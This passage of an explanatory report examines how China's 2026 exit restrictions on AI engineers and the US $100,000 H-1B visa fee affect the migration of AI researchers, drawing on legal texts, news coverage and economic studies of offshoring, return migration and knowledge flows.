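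CISTEC reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they have broken no export-control law. The wording of the technology clause fits Song and Guan's reading better. But the difference may matter little to an engineer trying to leave China, because the country's 2012 exit and entry law already lets State Council departments stop citizens who they believe may endanger national security or interests, even if those citizens have broken no law.

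It may also be easy to break the technology rules by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or spoken communication could count as sending controlled technology abroad. American law can similarly treat a conversation as an export. They also recommend keeping written records before sensitive trips and checking the legal position before an employee joins a foreign competitor or a joint research project. They think AI researchers are among the groups that need particular care.

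Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The authority need not give this notice if doing so might affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Article 6 does not name a body to hear appeals or set a deadline for the notice. Song and Guan say the notice must come before the restriction, but the translated text does not specify that order.

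The exception could cover a large share of technology cases, since the clause concerns security. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that people could face bans "without even these basic procedural protections", according to The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). People who first hear of a ban at passport control learn too late to save their trip, and a ban is hard to contest without knowing the reason for it.

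### Official reassurance and public alarm

A week before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online discussion, tried to reassure people that the rules targeted those involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). According to an official question-and-answer text, which the trading platform Webull carried in machine translation, the rules include the technology clause because some people had left China and then illegally transferred technology overseas.

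Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, presented the regulation as a protection for travellers in China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns matters such as warnings about dangerous destinations. Guo also pointed out that China recorded more than 697 million border crossings in 2025. That supports the claim that ordinary travel is free, but restricting a few thousand engineers would not visibly change the total.

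Many people were not reassured. In *The Globe and Mail*'s report *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), one Beijing resident said colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before the deadline. An immigration consultant there was advising clients to act early, though the increase in enquiries she received had begun with a change in New Zealand's visa policy. None of these people was an AI engineer, but engineers with something to lose have good reason not to speak to foreign reporters.

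Prior (2026) reported in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that foreign companies and investors were uneasy too. Two regulations in April had already widened the use of exit bans. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group in Spain, thinks the regulations were meant to punish foreign companies for moving their business or suppliers out of China. A multinational with a laboratory in Beijing therefore has to consider whether a commercial dispute could leave its local staff unable to travel.

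Taiwan's government worried about Taiwanese employees of Chinese technology companies. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of its Mainland Affairs Council, said the rules "legalise" border practices that had lacked a legal basis. Beijing replied that the rules give Taiwanese people better legal protection. Shen's description fits the technology clause better than exit bans in general, which the 2012 law already allowed.

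### Known uses of the rules

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have been publicly named as barred from leaving China under the technology clause. The reported exit ban on Manus's chief executive came six months before the clause took effect.

The absence of names is weak evidence that officials have not used the clause. China does not publish its exit bans, and Article 6 allows officials to withhold some of them even from the person banned. Safeguard Defenders found some 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, after a tenfold rise in five years. But this figure does not show how many engineers cannot leave, because courts can restrict people involved in many kinds of legal case, and a ministry can use the technology clause without going to court.

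### Fewer visits and earlier departures

The restrictions have been in force for only a few months, and most of their effects on migrant networks are still predictions.

| Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some senior AI staff need approval to travel | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Some of their spouses and children need it too | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Senior staff make fewer visits abroad | Likely, but no count of refused or cancelled trips |
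| Ambitious engineers emigrate earlier in their careers | Predicted |
| Emigrants become less willing to return | Predicted |
| Safety researchers meet less often | Predicted |

Limits on travel reduce both the know-how that Chinese engineers may give away at foreign conferences and the know-how they bring home. China probably needs what they bring home less than it did 20 years ago, because companies such as DeepSeek recruit mainly people who trained in China. Anyone can still download China's open-weight models, so the limits mainly protect unpublished work, such as plans for the next model.

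Researchers could use attendance records to check whether visits have fallen. They could count how often authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba presented their papers in person before and after May 2026, and compare them with authors from Chinese universities, who may be less affected by the limits. This comparison would help account for foreign visa decisions, since both groups apply to the same visa offices, but it would also need to allow for the Chinese scientific societies' boycott of NeurIPS.

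Bloomberg suggested that people with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warned that the May limits could undermine their goal of keeping specialists. A 23-year-old can still go to Stanford because no agency yet considers her important. If more people leave at that age, the diaspora will grow, but its new members will know less about how Chinese companies build their best models.

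### Returning without being sure of leaving again

The limits may also discourage people who are already abroad from coming home. Take an invented researcher in California who values her present job at 100 points. A job in Beijing has a 60 percent chance of turning out well, worth 130 points to her, and a 40 percent chance of turning out badly, worth 60. The move costs her 10 points. If she can go back to California when things turn out badly, the value of returning to China is

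0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 108,

so she goes. If she cannot leave China again, the 100 in that sum becomes 60, the total falls to 92, and she stays in California. If she is unsure whether she could leave, she should still go as long as she puts the chance of being stuck below one in two. A vague rule would therefore deter people who were close to undecided, and few of those with a much better offer in China.

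American visa policy affects her decision too, since she also needs permission to re-enter the United States. There is no evidence yet of how real emigrants have responded. The prominent scientists who left American posts for China earlier in 2026 moved before the border rules took effect, and most may have decided to move before the May report.

Citizenship also matters. A researcher who returns with an American green card is still a Chinese citizen, so Article 4 applies to her. If she had settled in the United States and become an American citizen, she would have automatically lost her Chinese nationality, because China does not recognise dual nationality. Emigrants who plan to return may now have a reason to naturalise first. That would not protect them completely, since China can also stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if another law provides for it.

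### Meetings on AI safety

The head of a Chinese AI company might now need approval to attend a meeting abroad such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Officials could grant it readily, since China wants to take part in international discussions of AI. But they would also be deciding who speaks to foreigners, and they may prefer professors and diplomats to the engineers who run a company's tests.

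Restrictions could also depend on what a meeting is about. If China's proposed ban on exporting AI malware technology takes effect, a Chinese researcher who wants to tell foreign colleagues how a model wrote an attack program may first have to ask whether doing so counts as an export. A video call would avoid the limits on travel but might still fall under the export rules.

Some visits have continued since the new rules took effect. Concordia AI sent a delegation to OpenAI in October. But Concordia AI does not build frontier models, so its staff are less likely to need approval than safety researchers at DeepSeek.

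## The $100,000 H-1B fee and where the work goes

China has made it harder for some AI engineers to leave. In the United States, President Trump proclaimed a $100,000 fee in September 2025 on many new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for foreign programmers and researchers. Courts have since blocked the fee. Studies of earlier visa limits suggest that companies respond by moving some of the work abroad, much of it to India, but there is little evidence yet that they have done so because of this fee.

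### Who has to pay

An employer applies for an H-1B visa on behalf of a worker with specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. The visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more, and technology companies are its biggest users, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 85,000 new visas a year, and a lottery decides who gets them when demand exceeds that limit. Universities are exempt from the limit. Indians make up about 70 percent of H-1B holders and Chinese citizens about 12 percent, according to the Straits Times report *Trump’s H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026).

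The White House's proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), barred new H-1B workers from entering the country for 12 months unless their employers paid the fee. Guidance from USCIS, the immigration agency, limited the restriction to workers who were outside the United States or could not switch to an H-1B from another visa. Officials could waive the fee in the national interest, but USCIS said waivers would be "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* (2025).

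In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a second fee of $103,265. It would apply to every visa that counts towards the annual limit, making it much broader for AI companies than the first fee.

| Worker | Fee proclaimed in 2025 | Fee proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Bangalore whom a Californian company hires | Yes | Yes |
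| Foreign student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins a company nearby | Normally no | Yes |
| Researcher abroad whom an American university hires | Yes | No |
| H-1B holder who stays with the same employer | No | No |

Most foreign AI researchers in America arrive as graduate students, so the proclaimed fee did not apply to most of them, but the proposed one would. The government expects the proposed fee to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). That is about $103,265 for each of 85,000 visas, so the estimate seems to assume that employers would still use them all. But the government acknowledges that applications for workers abroad fell by more than 90 percent after the first fee, according to Shen (2026) in *Comment to DHS’s NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265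 on All H-1B Visa*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce.

Judges have disagreed about whether the fee is a condition of entry, which a president can set, or a tax, which needs Congress. A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, and that case is now on appeal (Littler, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*). In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin of Massachusetts ruled that the fee was a tax and struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

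In September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The extension did not lift the court order, so USCIS still could not collect the money, according to a September update to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025). By early October, a judge in California had also thrown out the agencies' policies for applying the fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. No court appears to have revived the fee by early December.

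### The case for restriction

The White House argues mainly that the visa hurts American workers. The number of foreign workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, to almost 2.5 million, while total employment in those fields grew by 44.5 percent. According to the proclamation, IT outsourcing companies used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper staff. It cites a study of tech workers in which employers paid 36 percent less for entry-level H-1B positions than for full-time, traditional workers. Some Americans reported that to get severance pay, they had to train their replacements and keep quiet about it. Among recent computer engineering graduates, 7.5 percent were unemployed.

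The proclamation also cites a 2017 estimate that without foreign computer scientists, American ones would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001. The figures match a study by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales. The proclamation leaves out the study's findings that immigration lowered the prices of IT goods, raised their output, and helped Americans whose skills complemented those of the immigrants.

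A study by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen provides stronger support for restriction. It compared companies that won and lost H-1B lotteries, so chance decided who got the extra workers. An additional visa had no detectable effect on a company's patents, and the new worker at least partly replaced someone else there. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers and has sued over the fee, cites a study in which every 100 additional H-1B workers supported 183 other American jobs. The lottery is the better natural experiment, but comparing winners and losers cannot measure the jobs that an immigrant helps to create at other companies.

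On security, the White House cites investigations of outsourcing companies for visa fraud and money laundering. It adds that low wages discourage Americans from careers in technology, and that the country could lose its lead as a result. The proclamation does not mention foreign workers taking know-how home, but people who worry about that can also argue that someone who never works in an American laboratory cannot carry its methods to another country.

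Supporters can also claim that the policy affected the right companies. Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92 percent before Trump extended the fee, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). A flat fee deters employers of lower-paid workers most. Spread over three years, $100,000 adds 37 percent to the cost of a programmer on $90,000 a year, but under 7 percent to that of an AI researcher on $500,000. A new lottery rule also improves the odds for highly paid applicants and reduces them for entry-level ones, according to Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025). The leading AI companies could probably still hire the established researchers they most want, but the policy is a greater obstacle for start-ups and for people who are not yet well known.

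### Who has gone back to India

Xpheno, a talent consulting firm in Bengaluru, estimates that 15,100 Indian professionals returned to India in 2025, up 54 percent from 9,800 in 2024. Another 7,300 had returned in 2026 by the time The Straits Times published the figures in August. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 11,700 if the count ran to mid-August, or about 14,600 if it ran only to the end of June. Returns in 2026 therefore seem to be running below 2025's level, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the fee is driving people home.

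The fee was also in force for only the last three months of 2025, and it never applied to people who already held the visa. Layoffs are a more likely cause of most of the increase, because an H-1B holder who loses a job has 60 days to find another. The number of returnees is also small compared with the diaspora. The US government estimated about 583,000 H-1B holders in 2019. If 70 percent were Indian, the 15,100 returnees would equal less than 4 percent of the Indian holders, even if all of them had been H-1B holders returning from the United States.

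American and other foreign companies run about 2,000 engineering and service centres in India, which the industry calls global capability centres. These centres have hired about 100,000 people a year since 2023, so their expansion began well before the fee. The staffing firm Xpheno found that the 125 largest centres hired around 7,000 technology professionals with more than ten years' experience in the 12 months before August 2026. About 2,800 of them, or 40%, had returned from the United States, a number equal to about 3% of the industry's annual hiring.

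These returnees could teach junior colleagues how an American company works, as the early leaders of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory did. But the figures do not show how many of them worked on AI. Xpheno's co-founder, Kamal Karanth, said that Indian employers value returnees more than other candidates only if the returnees have AI expertise or special data skills, and that returnees have to accept lower pay.

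A 44-year-old technology worker whom The Straits Times called Deepak lost his job in October 2025 and soon found another, but was tired of worrying about his visa. In May he moved his family to Kerala after 15 years in America. Ram, a product manager, returned from Connecticut in early 2025, months before the proclamation, and was still deciding whether to start a business or become a farmer. Their accounts show how insecure life on an H-1B can feel, but not that the fee made either man leave or that an Indian AI laboratory gained anything.

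There appears to be no count of Indian AI companies founded by returnees. One example is Sarvam AI, among the best-known developers of language models in India. Its co-founder Vivek Raghavan earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked in the American chip-design industry, and Pratyush Kumar earned his doctorate in Zurich. Both had been back in India for years when they founded the company in 2023, so American visa policy in 2025 played no part in their return or the company's founding. Sarvam also used knowledge that had spread without migration when it built a model, released in 2025, on an open-weight model from Mistral in Paris.

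### What companies do after a refusal

Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, studied whether companies hire abroad when they cannot get H-1B visas. For *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), she combined visa records with government data on the foreign subsidiaries of American multinationals and used two natural experiments.

In 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on the visa with those that had used it less, before and after the cut. Heavy users might have been expanding abroad anyway, so she also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Companies that wanted similar numbers of visas received different numbers by chance, which makes it easier to attribute any later difference in foreign hiring to losing the lottery.

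Companies that got fewer visas hired more people at their existing foreign subsidiaries and opened subsidiaries in new countries. The jobs went mainly to India, China and Canada. India and China have many skilled engineers, while Canada is close and lets companies bring in foreign staff more easily. On average, a multinational hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa it was refused, and the most globalised companies hired about 0.9.

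A company that lost 100 visas would therefore add

100 × 0.4 = 40 jobs abroad on average, or 100 × 0.9 = 90 if it were among the most globalised.

The other 60 positions in the average case may have gone to Americans or stayed empty, which a supporter of restriction could see as a partial success. But the large technology companies that do much of America's AI work already have laboratories around the world, so they probably move closer to 90 positions abroad. A start-up with one office in San Francisco has no foreign subsidiary to employ the person and might do without them.

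The estimate may not fully apply to the fee. A lottery rejects candidates at random, whereas a company can pay the fee for the people it values most. The jobs that move abroad because of a fee are therefore likely to be more routine. Companies also now use AI for a lot of programming, and may respond to a visa refusal by hiring nobody.

### Growth on both sides of the Atlantic

Glennon counted jobs, but a country can also gain or lose ideas when its inventors move. Marta Prato of Bocconi University modelled this for the United States and the European Union in *The Global Race for Talent* (2025). In her model, inventors differ in ability, learn from the people around them, and decide whether to emigrate and whether to return. Emigrants stay in contact with colleagues at home, so some of what they learn reaches people who never moved.

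Prato used patent records to estimate how strong these effects are. Inventors who moved between Europe and the United States produced 33 percent more patents a year afterwards. They worked with their old colleagues less often, but those colleagues' patenting still rose by 16 percent a year. More inventors moved to the United States than to Europe.

In the model, doubling the H-1B programme raises the long-run growth rate by 9 percent in both the United States and Europe, for example from 1.5 percent a year to about 1.64 percent. Europe loses inventors, but they invent more in the United States and Europe learns from them.

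She also tested the opposite policy, a European tax cut for foreign and returning inventors large enough to end the net loss. European growth is 5 percent higher for the first 25 years because more inventors work in Europe, so a government that judged the policy after ten years would consider it a success. In the long run, growth is 6 percent lower because American innovation slows and Europe has less to learn from it.

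Prato's result depends on people at home making good use of what emigrants know, which may not happen in India. Breschi and colleagues found that inventors in India were not especially likely to cite Indian emigrants' patents, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that India on average lost knowledge when an inventor left. Most H-1B workers also never patent anything. Prato's model is therefore more relevant to a French researcher joining a laboratory in California than to a programmer at an outsourcing company.

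### When the home country catches up

People also return because their own countries have become richer. Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026), in *Catch-Up and Come Home*, measured return migration using the locations that software developers list on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found 277,502 developers who had appeared in at least two countries between 2012 and 2026. Of those they could follow for long enough, 8.8 percent had returned within five years. National rates ranged from under 1 percent for Tunisia and Cuba to 16 percent for Spain.

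They then measured how far the home country had caught up since each person left. If y is income per person, the measure is

catch-up = ln(y at home ÷ y abroad) now − ln(y at home ÷ y abroad) at departure.

Suppose a country's income rises from 10 to 15 percent of the American level after an engineer leaves. The catch-up is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The estimated coefficient is 0.315, so the engineer's chance of returning in any year is multiplied by e^(0.315 × 0.41), or about 1.14, which is an increase of about 14 percent.

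Varga and colleagues compared people who had followed the same route in different years, such as an engineer who left India for the United States before a period of fast growth and one who left after it. Distance and culture are the same for both, so they cannot explain the result. A change that affected only one route, such as a longer wait for Indians to get green cards, could still explain it.

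India's economic growth between 2015 and 2025 corresponds to a rise of about 10 percent in the yearly rate at which its developers return. Varga and colleagues forecast a further rise of 12 percent by 2035, and 7 percent for China, whose economy is projected to grow more slowly. These effects are modest: if 8.8 percent of a group would otherwise return within five years, a 12 percent increase brings that to about 10 percent. Economic growth at this pace cannot account for the one-year jump of 54 percent in Xpheno's figures, which again suggests layoffs, visa worries or a change in who was counted.

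The true return rate is probably higher than 8.8 percent. People forget to update their profiles, and the study treats the first country where a developer appears as home, even if they had already emigrated. Varga and colleagues cite research using employment records in which 38 percent of skilled migrants returned within a decade.

### China's K visa and the ratio of 30 to one

China was trying to attract foreigners while the United States was raising the price of hiring them. Its K visa, available since October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates move to China without a job offer or a sponsor. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, warned the Trump administration that the visa could become a "powerful magnet". China has also offered foreign scientists generous research grants.

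A year later, The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one person in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) attributes the figure to a Carnegie Endowment study led by Damien Ma. That study is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in which Ma and Binyi Yang count NeurIPS authors.

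The "30" are authors who took their first degree in China and worked in the United States. The "one" is an author who took a first degree in the United States and worked in China. The ratio compares how many such people there were in 2025, not how many moved that year. It therefore leaves out several groups that a reader of the headlines might expect it to include:

- A French or Indian researcher in Beijing is foreign but does not count, because the first degree was not American.
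- A returnee such as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, does not count as the "one" either, because he took his first degree in China.
- A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Boston and went home does count, although China has not recruited a foreigner.

The ratio is good evidence that few people with American first degrees do leading AI research in China. But it cannot show whether the K visa has worked or what the H-1B fee did, since NeurIPS had chosen its 2025 papers before either existed. IANS also reports experts' warning that researchers in the sample probably decided to go to America years earlier, before the recent restrictions.

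IANS adds that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States rose over three years. This seems to conflict with Carnegie's finding that more of them stay in China, unless the figure is their share of all researchers in the United States. That reading fits Carnegie's data, in which Chinese-trained researchers outside China kept roughly the same share of the whole sample while the share of all authors working in the United States fell sharply.

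### Admitting or refusing AI researchers

A country that admits a researcher gets the person's work and usually a contact in the home country, but the person may later leave with know-how from its laboratories. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers, of whom 87 stayed in the United States and ten went to China. Refusing to admit a group like this would keep the ten from taking home what they had learned in America, but the United States would also lose the 87 who stayed.

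The refused researchers would also keep working somewhere. If Glennon's results hold for AI, a large company would hire many of them at a laboratory abroad and teach them some of its methods there. Supporters of restriction can reply that the company could keep its most sensitive work at headquarters, so an engineer in Bangalore would learn less than one in California. That is probably true of frontier training methods, though it also means the company gets less from the engineer. Staff abroad might still learn the company's safety practices, which they would be less likely to learn at a local start-up.

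When the United States refuses people matters at least as much as how many it refuses. Someone turned away before graduate school has learned little there that is not in published papers, while someone who cannot get a work visa after a doctorate leaves with five years of American training and a network of American colleagues. If the aim is to keep know-how in the country, the end of a doctorate is therefore the worst time to make someone leave. The proclaimed fee mostly did not apply to those graduates, but companies that want to hire them would have to pay the proposed $103,265 fee. Texas has already made hiring harder at its public universities, which since January 2026 have needed written permission from a state agency to sponsor an H-1B worker.
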